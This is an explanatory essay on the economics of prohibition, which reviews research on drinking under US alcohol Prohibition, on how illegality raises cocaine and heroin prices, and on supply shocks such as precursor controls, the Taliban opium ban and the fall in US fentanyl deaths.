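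A 10 to 20 percent fall in cirrhosis deaths implies a larger fall in drinking, because Dills and Miron estimate that a 1 percent change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4 to 0.7 percent. If that relationship holds for large changes, a 10 percent fall in deaths implies that drinking fell by 14 to 23 percent, and a 20 percent fall in deaths implies 27 to 43 percent. The upper part of that range overlaps with Miron and Zwiebel's estimate of a 30 to 40 percent fall in the later years of Prohibition, so the two studies disagree less about drinking than they appear to from their headline numbers.

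Dills and Miron found the small fall surprising. Using Thornton's figure of a 500 percent rise in alcohol prices and a mid-range elasticity, they calculated that cirrhosis should have almost disappeared. But that calculation assumes each extra percent on the price removes the same amount of drinking, which cannot hold when the price rises sixfold. If prices instead tripled, or rose to 1.7 times their old level after inflation, a constant elasticity of −0.5 predicts that drinking would fall by about 24 percent and cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 17 percent, which is almost exactly what they found.

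### Arrests for drunkenness

Cirrhosis responds slowly to changes in drinking, so Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used two sets of police figures on arrests. The World League Against Alcoholism, which supported Prohibition, surveyed up to 301 cities for 1910–23. The Moderation League, which opposed it, covered up to 599 cities for 1914–25. Before 1920 both series followed recorded drinking closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.95.

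Arrests fell for eight years in a row, reached their lowest point in 1920 and then rose. From 1923 they levelled off at 36 to 52 percent below their pre-1918 average. Comparisons that start in 1920 can mislead because arrests were unusually low that year. For example, the Cato Institute paper cites a study of 30 large cities in which arrests for drunkenness and disorderly conduct rose by 41 percent between 1920 and 1921.

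Dills and colleagues then controlled for each city's own trend, income, alcohol taxes, the share of young people in the population, and state and wartime bans. They found that Prohibition reduced arrests by roughly 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had about zero effect in 1923–25. Arrests in the later years were still far below their old level, but no lower than the trends and the other factors would have predicted without Prohibition.

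The finding of no later effect depends heavily on that prediction. Most of the influences, including Prohibition, had a single value for the whole country each year. The Moderation League's figures cover twelve years, so data from hundreds of cities do little to separate the effect of the ban from the effects of changes in taxes or in the number of young people. If arrests before 1920 were falling partly because of new restrictions on alcohol, extending that trend into the 1920s would also understate Prohibition's effect.

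Police behaviour could bias the result in either direction. If officers became stricter with drunks after 1920, arrests would overstate drinking. If they ignored drunks to make Prohibition look like a success, or charged them under the Prohibition laws instead, arrests would understate it. Dills and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot resolve this, but they are somewhat reassured that cirrhosis data show a similar pattern.

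### Which years should count as normal?

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline, meaning how much Americans would have drunk without the ban. Cirrhosis deaths began to fall slowly in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached their low Prohibition level by 1919. Deaths in 1925 were therefore much lower than in 1915 but hardly lower than in 1919.

But alcohol was already restricted by 1919. In August 1917 Congress banned the use of food crops to make spirits, which closed the distilleries, and it closed the breweries in September 1918. From July 1919 a wartime law forbade the sale of liquor for drinking. It is reasonable to start from 1919 to measure what the Eighteenth Amendment added, but in judging whether banning alcohol works, part of the fall in drinking before 1920 may count as an effect of the ban.

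Dills and Miron doubt that these wartime measures explain much of the fall. Congress provided no money to enforce them, and people could still drink existing stocks. The war and the influenza epidemic of 1918 may also have killed many people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis, and immigration had dropped sharply. Thornton adds that deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis also fell in Britain, Ireland and Denmark during the war, and kept falling in the 1920s without a ban.

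In Dills and Miron's data, recorded drinking showed no decline until 1918, about ten years after cirrhosis deaths had begun to fall. A drop in drinking therefore probably did not start the fall in deaths. That is a good reason not to credit the fall to prohibition laws, but it also makes cirrhosis a less reliable measure of how much people drank in the 1920s.

Tax records resumed after repeal, so the years that followed offer a second baseline. Skeptic puts consumption in those years at 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, less than half the level before Prohibition. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023) report in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that consumption per person in 1934 was 63 percent below its 1910 peak. It did not recover until 1973, according to VoxEU's *Legalise it*.

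These figures are from after the ban, so they show its effect only if the habits it created outlasted it. Blocker argues that they did. He says Prohibition destroyed the old saloons and most of the legal industry, and that some young people grew up drinking less. The Great Depression is the obvious alternative explanation. Jacks and colleagues note that cigarette consumption per person fell by only about 10 percent between 1929 and 1934, which suggests to them that lower incomes were not the main cause. The comparison is rough, though, because smokers who are short of money may give up other things before cigarettes.

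The 63 percent fall, which would leave drinking at 37 percent of its earlier level, also looks inconsistent with Miron and Zwiebel, who estimate 60 to 70 percent at the end of Prohibition and just after it. Part of the gap is probably because Jacks and colleagues start from the peak year of 1910, and because tax records leave out illegal liquor, which remained on sale after repeal.

Alcohol consumption stayed flat when Prohibition ended in 1933. Prohibition may have had lasting effects on habits, in which case a comparison with the 1930s understates what it did. Or other changes may have reduced Americans' taste for alcohol, which would suggest that the ban was no longer reducing drinking much by the end.

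### What happened when counties went wet again

The Twenty-First Amendment repealed national Prohibition but left states free to remain dry, and many let each county decide by referendum. Places therefore legalised alcohol in different years, so researchers could compare them, which was not possible for the start of national Prohibition because it took effect everywhere at once in 1920.

Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, followed counties from 1933 to 1939. Infant deaths rose by 4.0 percent in counties that legalized alcohol sales and by 4.7 percent in neighboring dry counties, presumably because people there could cross the county line to buy alcohol. Together these estimates imply that repeal could account for 26,960 infant deaths.

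Infant deaths rose both in wet counties and in the dry counties beside them, so comparing only these two groups would have shown almost no difference and might have suggested that legal alcohol did no harm. Alcohol from wet states may likewise have hidden some of the effect of the state bans before 1920.

Jacks and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effects lasted by examining deaths from 1990 to 2004 among people born between 1930 and 1941, who were then 49 to 74 years old. They compared states that began allowing alcohol sales at different times with Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma, which stayed dry throughout. People born after their state began allowing sales had a death rate 3.3 percent higher, or about 0.6 more deaths a year per 1,000 people.

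Several checks suggest that mothers' drinking during pregnancy was the cause. Children who were at least a year old when their state legalized alcohol showed no increase. Deaths from heart disease rose by 4.3 percent and from stroke by 7.2 percent, while deaths in motor accidents, which drinking in pregnancy should not affect, did not change. The result also held after controlling for state incomes and New Deal spending. But the main comparison includes only three dry states, and nobody recorded how much the mothers drank.

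Both studies help test the claim that Prohibition had stopped working by its later years, although neither measures total drinking. If alcohol had been as easy to get in 1932 as in 1935, legalising it should have made little difference to babies. The studies' results suggest that the ban was still keeping some women from drinking when it ended. However, pregnant women are a small and probably atypical group of drinkers, and the cost and risk of an illegal bar may have deterred them more than it deterred heavy-drinking men.

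### Two modern bans

Better records exist for more recent bans. South Africa suspended alcohol sales several times during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality*, Kai Barron and colleagues studied a five-week ban that the government imposed without warning in July 2020. Because drinkers had no time to stock up, the researchers could look for a sudden change in the number of deaths. They found that the ban reduced deaths from injuries, such as those from road crashes and assaults, by at least 14 percent.

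Illegal suppliers had little time to organise in five weeks, so the South African case resembles the first months of Prohibition more than its later years. The Indian state of Bihar, which has more than 100 million people, is a better guide to a lasting ban. It outlawed the sale and consumption of alcohol in April 2016. Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues (2024) used national household surveys to compare Bihar with neighbouring states before and after the ban. The share of men in Bihar who said they drank at least once a week fell from about 15 percent in the 2015–16 survey to about 8 percent in the 2019–21 survey, while in the neighbouring states it stayed at about 10 percent.

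Reported weekly drinking among men in Bihar had fallen by roughly half several years into the ban, a larger drop than most estimates for late Prohibition. But the figure measures how many men drank weekly, not how much they drank, and some men had a reason to lie to interviewers once drinking was a crime. Bihar's law may also have deterred more people, because the Volstead Act never made drinking itself illegal.

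National estimates and arrest records both indicate that drinking fell substantially in the first years of American Prohibition, and most researchers accept that illegal supply later offset part of the decline. Researchers still disagree about the later years, with estimates ranging from no clear effect to a fall of about 40 percent. Better statistical methods alone will not settle this, because the answer depends on how much Americans would have drunk in the late 1920s if alcohol had stayed legal.

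## How much of a drug's price comes from its being illegal?

At least half the street price of cocaine, and a larger share of heroin's, comes from the drugs being illegal. Economists disagree about whether the share is closer to half or to nearly all. The evidence is better than for bootleg liquor, because undercover agents have bought drugs for decades and laboratories have tested their purity. The same records suggest that punishing sellers more harshly under an existing ban adds much less to the price than the ban itself does.

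### What buyers of cocaine were paying for

Caulkins and Reuter (1998), in *What Price Data Tell Us About Drug Markets*, estimated what made up the American retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Cost | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail sellers' labour | 13% |
| Higher-level dealers' labour | about 3% |
| Drugs and assets lost to seizure | 8–11% |
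| Money laundering fees | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for the risk of injury or death | 33% |

The last two rows are compensation for risk and make up 57 percent of the price. Most of the import cost is risk compensation too. In their 2010 essay, Caulkins and Reuter note that a courier firm would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. A kilogram of cocaine cost under $1,500 when it left Colombia and around $15,000 in Miami, so smuggling added roughly $13,500.

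Illegality also raises the cost of labour. Simple machines could dilute and pack cocaine far more cheaply, but dealers do it by hand because the police might find a fixed workshop. They also keep little stock at the point of sale and have to watch for police and robbers.

Sellers at the end of the chain add most of the price. In figures that Caulkins and Reuter give for a later year, a kilogram of pure cocaine cost $2,400 at export, $19,000 in Los Angeles, $27,000 when dealers sold it by the ounce and $122,000 at retail. Street dealers add so much because they spread their risk over very little cocaine, though they are not especially well paid. For example, a smuggler who moves 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for the danger would have to add $10 a gram, while a street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year and wants $50,000 would have to add $100 a gram.

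### How researchers put a price on danger

The 13 percent for retail labour comes from a study of street dealers in Washington, DC, by Reuter, MacCoun and Murphy. In 1988 a typical daily dealer there worked 66 hours a month and sold $3,600 worth of drugs. Such dealers could earn about $7 an hour in legal work, so they gave up $462 in wages, or 13 percent of sales. The accounts of a Chicago gang in the 1990s suggest a higher figure, since its street sellers earned about $470 for every $1,000 they sold, although part of that was presumably payment for risk.

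The risk figures need more assumptions. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003) set out the calculation for the Washington dealers in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*. A regular dealer made $27,000 a year after paying for the drugs. Over that year he had a 22 percent chance of going to prison (for 18 months on average), a 7 percent chance of serious injury and a 1.4 percent chance of being killed.

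The Washington researchers then assumed what these dangers were worth to him. They put a year in prison at $27,000, a serious injury at $30,000 and each 1 percent risk of death at $7,500. His earnings after allowing for risk were therefore:

$27,000 − (0.22 × 1.5 × $27,000) − (0.07 × $30,000) − (1.4 × $7,500) ≈ $5,500

That works out to $6.65 an hour, close to the $7 he could have earned legally. The theory predicts this because people should keep entering the trade until it pays no better than other work. But the match depends on the assumed values, including $7,500 for a 1 percent risk of death, which implies that a life is worth $750,000. If dealers valued their lives at twice that, the same year of dealing would have left them about $5,000 worse off than doing nothing.

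The share of the price attributed to physical risk is also specific to its time and place. Washington's drug markets were near their most violent in the late 1980s, and Caulkins and Reuter warn that the figure may not apply to later years.

### Comparing cocaine with espresso

The cost table shows what buyers paid for, but not what cocaine would cost if it were legal. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, Miron (2003) tried to estimate the legal price in two ways.

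He first compared retail prices with the price farmers received for the raw material. A pure gram of cocaine sold for $122 in the United States and took around 50 cents' worth of coca leaf to make, so the retail price was 262 times the farm price. For heroin the ratio was 844. Earlier writers had treated such ratios as evidence of an enormous effect of prohibition, but Miron found large ones for legal goods as well:

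| Product | Retail price ÷ farm price |
|---|---|
| Ground coffee | 3–3.5 |
| Cigarettes | 30 |
| Milk chocolate | 88 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Beer from a liquor store | 139–185 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |

If legal cocaine had the same markup as ground coffee, the black-market price would be about 80 times the legal one. With the same markup as espresso, cocaine's black-market price would be only twice its legal price, and heroin's would be six times its legal price. Miron prefers the espresso comparison because street dealers sell small amounts in processed form.

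This method probably understates the effect of the ban. Most of the price of an espresso pays for the shop, the staff and the machine, which would cost the same even if the beans were twice as expensive. Miron multiplies the cost of coca leaf by the espresso ratio, which in effect assumes that a legal gram of cocaine would cost about $60. A pharmacy could probably sell a packaged gram for much less.

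### Comparing street drugs with medical supplies

Miron's second method used the prices of legal cocaine, which doctors use as a local anaesthetic and laboratories use in drug tests. In 100-gram lots, one supplier charged about $49 a gram, while the black-market price was about $34, so at first sight the ban did not seem to raise the price.

But only one company made bulk cocaine legally in the United States, so it could charge a monopoly price. When a buyer asked to import from Europe, the DEA found that foreign prices were 13 to 22 percent of the American price. Miron therefore divided that American price by 5.7, which gave a competitive price of under $9 a gram. The black-market price was about four times that.

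Heroin required more guesswork because American doctors cannot prescribe it. Miron started with a laboratory supplier's price for a 25-milligram sample, which was equivalent to $4,680 a gram. He divided this by 10.9, because the same supplier charged up to 10.9 times the pharmaceutical price for morphine, and then by 5.7, assuming that heroin had the same monopoly markup as cocaine. This put the black-market price at 19 times the legal one. A different calculation, based on the price and strength of medical morphine, put it at 13 times.

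The two methods together give these ranges:

| | Cocaine | Heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market price ÷ legal price, earlier research | 10–40 | Hundreds |
| Black-market price ÷ legal price, Miron | 2–4 | 6–19 |
| Share of the price due to illegality, on Miron's figures | 50–75% | 83–95% |

### Why Miron's multiples are lower

Earlier researchers attributed nearly all of the rise in price between farm and street to prohibition. Legal goods also need transport, storage and shops, so part of that rise would remain if drugs were legal.

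Legal businesses also bear costs that drug dealers avoid. Miron estimates that taxes were 26 percent of American national income in 1995, that safety and environmental rules added about 10 percent to retail prices, and that companies in industries such as soft drinks and tobacco spent about 10 percent of revenue on advertising. Including smaller items such as permits and insurance, he concludes that these costs roughly double the prices of legal goods.

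The ban also imposes costs on dealers. Miron estimates that it doubles wages and that the authorities seize 25 to 30 percent of the cocaine bound for the United States. He calculates that enforcement doubles or triples dealers' costs, roughly enough to cancel what they save by avoiding taxes and rules. He adds that the full effect must be larger, because this figure leaves out bribes and the inefficiency of working on a small scale.

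The 1990 cost table can be reconciled with Miron's range. Subtracting the costs of importing, seizures, money laundering and risk compensation leaves about 19 percent of the street price, which suggests that cocaine cost about five times what it would have if legal. If taxes, regulation and advertising doubled the legal price to 38 percent of the street price, the multiple would fall to about 2.6. Legal firms would also use machines instead of hand labour, which would lower the legal price and raise the multiple again.

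Governments would probably tax legal drugs more heavily than ordinary goods. Miron notes that taxes on alcohol and cigarettes can double or triple the price without creating a black market. Legal cocaine taxed that heavily could cost about as much as illegal cocaine does now.

### Cannabis after legalisation

Legalisation tests these estimates, because the price should fall if the ban was keeping it high. Many American states have legalised cannabis sales, and Canada did so nationally in 2018.

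The American experience supports the theory. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, reports that for-profit legalisation substantially increased production and potency, lowered prices and led older users to consume more. It is less clear how much money organised crime lost, and Aziani says the amount appears to vary by place. Miron's analysis suggests that one reason some illegal trade would survive is that unlicensed growers still avoid the taxes and rules that licensed shops must follow.

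Cannabis sellers faced little risk of prison before legalisation. In 1997 American state prisons held about 27,000 people whose main offence involved marijuana, while at least 1.1 million people sold it. Caulkins and Reuter calculate that a seller could expect at least 40 years of selling for each year in prison. By contrast, street sellers of cocaine and heroin in Washington spent about a fifth of their time locked up. Large-scale production therefore probably explains more of the fall in cannabis prices than the end of prison risk does.

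This makes cannabis a poor guide to how far the prices of other drugs would fall or how much their use would rise. More than half of people in their twenties in the United States and parts of Europe have tried cannabis, but fewer than 10 percent have tried cocaine or heroin. Aziani points out that legalising cannabis mostly gave people easier and cheaper access to a drug they could already get.

### Prices fell while the prisons filled

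The 1990 cost table implies that doubling a seller's risk of prison should raise the price of cocaine by about 24 percent. But between 1985 and 2005, the risk probably rose more than fivefold while the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by about three quarters.

The number of people in prison or jail for drug offences rose from 42,000 in 1980 to 470,000 in 2000, according to Caulkins and MacCoun. Estimates based on weak data suggest that the number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000.

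Cocaine and heroin prices fell between 1981 and 1996, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The official series originally showed a drop of about 80 percent for both drugs, which was later revised to about 76 percent for cocaine and 60 percent for heroin. Both versions rely on what undercover agents paid, which may differ from what ordinary users paid, but researchers who talked to users and dealers also heard that prices had dropped.

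The timing of the price decline doesn't fit a fall in demand, which would be the simplest explanation. Prices fell fastest in the 1980s, when occasional cocaine use was declining but the number of heavy users was growing. Caulkins and MacCoun cite an estimate that total demand for cocaine was stable over the decade. Weaker demand could explain only part of the slower decline after 1990.

A better explanation for the fall in price during the 1980s is that cocaine was still a new mass-market product. In 1980 a small number of experienced suppliers may have been charging far more than their costs and risks required. As others entered the trade, competition would have pushed the price down even as police arrested more people. Suppliers also became more efficient, as computer makers did, and found new routes, shifting from Miami, a main entry point in 1980, to the south-western border by 1990.

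The people selling cocaine also changed. In the early 1980s, affluent people often sold it to their friends. By 1990, most sellers did it for a living, and many were young people with few legal job prospects. They had less to lose from a conviction, so they may have accepted less money for the risk. Prison could add to this effect, because a criminal record makes it harder to leave drug dealing for legal work.

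Violence probably also declined after the early 1990s, as dealers and users grew older. Physical danger accounted for a third of the price in the 1990 table, so halving that danger would lower the price by about 16 percent. Caulkins and Reuter consider this plausible but have little data to test it.

### Why dealers may not charge for extra risk

Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that dealers may misjudge their risks partly because they decide about each batch separately. In their example, a dealer who sells 60 batches over a year has about a one-in-three chance of being arrested or killed. For a single batch, the chance is less than 1 percent and the profit is $450. Someone who would refuse to take on the whole year might therefore agree to sell one batch, and then another.

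Dealers who have sold one batch successfully are more willing to accept the next. About nine in ten new dealers would get through three months without trouble, and by then they may see giving up the income as a loss. Many also underestimate the danger because police often arrest connected groups of dealers together, so a dealer outside those groups may know hardly anyone who has gone to prison.

Caulkins and MacCoun acknowledge a weakness in this argument. People also tend to give too much weight to small chances of disaster, and when their model included that tendency, nobody in it chose to deal. Misjudgement can also explain why longer sentences failed to raise prices, but it can explain why prices fell by three quarters only if dealers' judgement became much worse over time.

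### Having a ban and enforcing it harder

Even though prices fell, tougher enforcement may have kept them from falling further. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, tested this with cocaine prices from different cities and years. They estimated that increases in punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

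A price increase of 5 to 15 percent is small compared with the effect of the ban, which on Miron's figures made cocaine 100 to 300 percent more expensive. With an elasticity of −0.5, an increase as large as the ban's would reduce use by 29 to 50 percent, while the smaller increase would reduce it by only 2 to 7 percent. The effect on use could be larger if buyers respond more strongly to price. In an earlier version of their paper, Kuziemko and Levitt (2001) put the smaller increase at 10 to 15 percent and estimated that it might have cut cocaine consumption by as much as 20 percent.

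Pollack and Reuter draw the same distinction in their 2014 review, *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They accept that prohibition itself keeps prices far above likely legal levels, but find only weak evidence that extra enforcement raises prices, even at the level of the trade that police target, let alone at retail. They therefore question whether countries that already enforce their bans strictly gain much from doing more.

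The evidence is too thin to show that enforcement has zero effect on prices. The few studies that Pollack and Reuter reviewed measured enforcement and prices in many ways. Mejia's commentary on the review, *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions* (2014), adds that researchers can rarely study a change in enforcement that happened for reasons unrelated to the drug market. If police make more arrests where cheap drugs are spreading, a simple comparison will associate arrests with low prices even if each arrest pushes the price up.

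A comparison between countries suggests that tougher enforcement has some effect on drug prices. Caulkins and Reuter model the total price of a purchase as proportional to its size raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that ten times as much cocaine costs ten times as much money, and a lower exponent means a larger markup on small amounts. One set of estimates gives 0.87 for Britain and 0.83 for the United States, where enforcement is harsher. By these estimates, a gram bought alone costs about 2.5 times as much as a gram bought as part of a kilogram in Britain, and about 3.2 times as much in the United States. But American drug markets may also be more violent, which would raise the markup too.

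Newer evidence also does not show a strong link between imprisonment and price. American imprisonment for drug offences began to decline gradually in the mid-2000s, and heroin still became cheaper. Midgette and Reuter, in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, report that heroin's price fell from $1,126 per pure gram in 2010 to $724 in 2014, and that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s. Better tests are now difficult because the DEA stopped publishing its price and purity series in 2016 and no longer gives researchers the data.

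Caulkins and Reuter conclude that the United States could have cut the number of its drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 with only modest effects on drug prices and use. They limit this conclusion to large, established markets. When a drug has few users, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and even modest policing puts each seller at high risk. In most models of drug markets, once use reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level, it tends to keep growing by itself.

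Enforcement might therefore work much better if it starts before a drug becomes popular. Methamphetamine was common on the American West Coast in 1995 but not in Missouri, where it later became widespread. Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement may have delayed its arrival by a decade or more, since popular legal products usually spread much faster. They admit there is almost no direct evidence for this, because nobody can observe how many people would have used the drug without the ban.

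## When has cutting off supply reduced drug use?

A *supply shock* is a sudden fall in the amount of a good reaching the market. Drug use or deaths fell sharply after supply shocks to methamphetamine in the United States and heroin in Australia, and a shock probably contributed to the fall in American fentanyl deaths since 2023. Longer prison sentences for dealers have rarely had effects this large. The methamphetamine market recovered within eighteen months, but Australian heroin deaths stayed below their old peak for more than a decade.

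### How users respond to price

In 2014 the economist Craig Gallet pooled 462 published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs. Demand for marijuana responded less to price than demand for cocaine or heroin did. Short-run and long-run estimates also differed.

A brief supply shock ends before users have made their full long-run response to the higher price. If a price triples, use falls by 42 percent when the elasticity is −0.5 and by 67 percent when it is −1. A four-month shortage may produce only the smaller fall, even if users would eventually have cut back further.

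After Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen, smuggled khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, became more expensive in the Saudi region of Jazan. Users chewed less khat but spent nearly twice as much on it, which implies a price elasticity smaller than one in size. *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior* reports an elasticity of −2.38, based on how users said they would respond to further price rises of 10 to 50 percent. With an elasticity that large, spending should have fallen, so asking users what they would do can be misleading.

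Drug prices can also rise without buyers paying more per purchase, because dealers who run short often dilute what they sell. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of a $100 gram of powder that is 50 percent cocaine, which costs $200 per pure gram. If the purity fell to 25 percent, the buyer would still pay $100, but the price per pure gram would double to $400.

### Methamphetamine precursors in 1995

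Governments can try to reduce the supply of a synthetic drug by controlling its precursor chemicals. They require chemical firms to register, keep records and check their customers, and they close firms that sell to illegal laboratories. A few chemical firms may supply hundreds of laboratories, so closing one firm can disrupt far more production than raiding one laboratory. But many precursors have legal uses, and chemists can often make the same drug from other chemicals.

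In 1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had probably provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs: Methamphetamine, Public Health, and Crime* (2009). The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

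The government removed two firms, but demand for what they sold remained. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions took up to eighteen months to get close to their old levels.

Later precursor controls had a similar record. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* cites two examples from recent research on fentanyl. American rules on methamphetamine precursors in the 2000s reduced harm "for at least some months", but use then grew substantially. After China restricted carfentanil, a more potent relative of fentanyl, in 2017, American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 and began to climb again in 2019.

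### Australia's heroin shortage

Around Christmas 2000, heroin users in Sydney and other Australian cities began reporting that the drug had suddenly become hard to find. Opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent, according to *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026).

In a 2003 study of the shortage, Don Weatherburn and colleagues surveyed 165 heroin users in south-western Sydney. The price had risen and purity had fallen, and users were taking less heroin and spending less on it. If they had responded only to price, with an elasticity of −0.5, they would have spent more. A likely explanation is that heroin also took longer to find, which, as Kleiman argued, reduces both purchases and spending.

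Some users switched drugs. Weatherburn and colleagues found more use of other drugs, mainly cocaine, and warned that this might have offset some of the health benefits. Reuter told Filter that methamphetamine use also increased immediately afterward, but that until a few years ago a fair reading of the research would have shown substantial benefits. Overdose deaths stayed below their 1999 peak for more than a decade.

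Researchers disagree about how much of the shortage the police caused. Caulkins and Reuter attribute it to the closing of a major supply route. Weatherburn and colleagues credit law enforcement "at least in part".

### The Taliban's opium ban

Before 2022, Afghanistan produced around 80 percent of the world's illegal opium, the raw material for heroin. The Taliban took power in August 2021 and outlawed poppy growing in April 2022. According to KabulNow (2026), the area planted with poppies fell from 232,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,200 in 2025, and opium production fell from 6,200 tons to 296.

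Caulkins and Reuter had given good reasons to expect little effect on users abroad, since prices in producing countries make up only 1 to 2 percent of the retail price in rich countries. Afghan opium prices had swung widely without any visible effect on street heroin in London.

The price of opium rose about fivefold after the ban, and this time heroin became much more expensive too. In twelve important markets for Afghan heroin, the price per pure gram nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from around $250 to almost $500, according to UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) findings reported by KabulNow.

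Higher opium prices alone can't explain that increase. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) estimates that 296 tons of opium would make 22 to 34 tons of export-quality heroin, so each kilogram of heroin takes roughly 9 to 13 kilograms of opium. An extra $400 per kilogram of opium therefore adds only about $4 to $5 to the cost of a gram of heroin. The rest of the increase probably reflects a shortage of heroin itself, or traffickers holding back stock because they expect a shortage. The increase would also fit the multiplicative account of drug prices, in which each seller adds a percentage markup.

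The effect on heroin use is less clear. UNODC reports "some signs" of falling availability and use, but traffickers have been selling from stocks built up before the ban. UNODC estimates that the opium stored in Afghanistan could last until the end of 2026, so the ban's full effect on users may come more than four years after the law.

By then Afghan farmers may be growing much more opium. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) covers the latest UNODC survey, released in October 2026, which found that the planted area had risen to more than 43,000 hectares and production to just under 1,500 tonnes. Farmers hid small plots inside cereal fields or walled compounds and staggered their harvests. The Taliban say they eradicated 22,000 hectares during the year. A Taliban spokesman rejected the survey's findings, according to Pajhwok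 Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

Farmers have a strong incentive to replant. Opium sold for about $500 a kilogram in 2026, up from less than $100 before the ban, and the 2026 harvest was worth nearly $750 million. At the old price, the entire 6,200-ton crop of 2022 would have been worth less than $620 million. In *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026), farmers also described debts, failed crops and a lack of other ways to earn a living. UNODC says it is too early to tell whether the increase will last.

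Other suppliers have begun to replace the lost supply. European authorities seized heroin from airline passengers in 2024 and early 2025, and the drug is believed to have come from in and around Myanmar (UN News, 2025). UNODC warns that heroin users and traffickers may turn to synthetic opioids, which need no poppies and can be more dangerous.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, largely replaced heroin in the United States after about 2014, and this change has become the main test of the iron law of prohibition. American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years, to 76,000 in 2023, but began to fall in the middle of that year. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) reports that deaths involving fentanyl halved over the next two years.

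Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a disruption in the fentanyl trade caused a substantial part of the decline. They combined several kinds of evidence, because no one keeps a direct record of how much fentanyl reaches the market:

- **Purity.** Fentanyl powder seized by the authorities fell from about 25 percent pure at its peak in 2023 to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. The amount of fentanyl in counterfeit pills fell too.
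- **Seizures.** The number of fentanyl seizures was 37 percent lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023, although fentanyl remained a political priority.
- **Online discussion.** Users of the website Reddit began complaining of a "drought" in July 2023. In one forum the word appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads before that month and in 143 of 3,993 afterwards, according to *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a conference paper on the same evidence. That is about 27 times as often.
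- **Canada.** Opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with ambulance calls and hospital admissions.

If dealers charged the same for a gram of powder, the drop in purity made a gram of pure fentanyl about 2.3 times as expensive. With a price elasticity of −0.5, users would take about 34 percent less. Synthetic opioid deaths fell by just over a third by the end of 2024, although deaths don't necessarily fall in proportion to the amount people take.

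### Did China cause it?

The comparison with Canada is the main reason for suspecting Chinese precursors. Mexican traffickers make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, while Canadian traffickers mostly import the chemicals and make the fentanyl themselves. A police operation on the Mexican border or a war between Mexican cartels should have had little effect on Canada, but Mexican and Canadian producers both relied on chemicals from China.

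China restricted fentanyl and related substances during the first Trump administration, and Mexican groups responded by buying precursors from Chinese firms and making the drug themselves. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to act against those firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy says the government shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

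The timing is a problem for this explanation, because deaths began to fall months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, one of the researchers, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations with Washington were tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its efforts. An employee of a Chinese chemical manufacturer told the Inquirer that some firms had left the business, but that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble".

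The DEA did later report that many Mexican producers had difficulty obtaining key precursors in 2024. This supports the idea that precursor controls helped prolong the decline, even if they did not start it. Midgette and Reuter (Reuter also worked on the supply-shock study) describe the evidence for a shock as strong and the link to China as less certain. Reuter told Fortune (2026) that information about China's actions was limited, but "we thought we could make a case".

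### Objections to the supply-shock explanation

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested whether overdose deaths followed fentanyl purity in each region of the United States. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national purity figure doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent. Deaths fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South, and rose by 9 percent in the West. If purity drove deaths, they should have risen in all four regions. Over the following year, purity fell by more than half, and deaths fell by 44 to 49 percent in every region.

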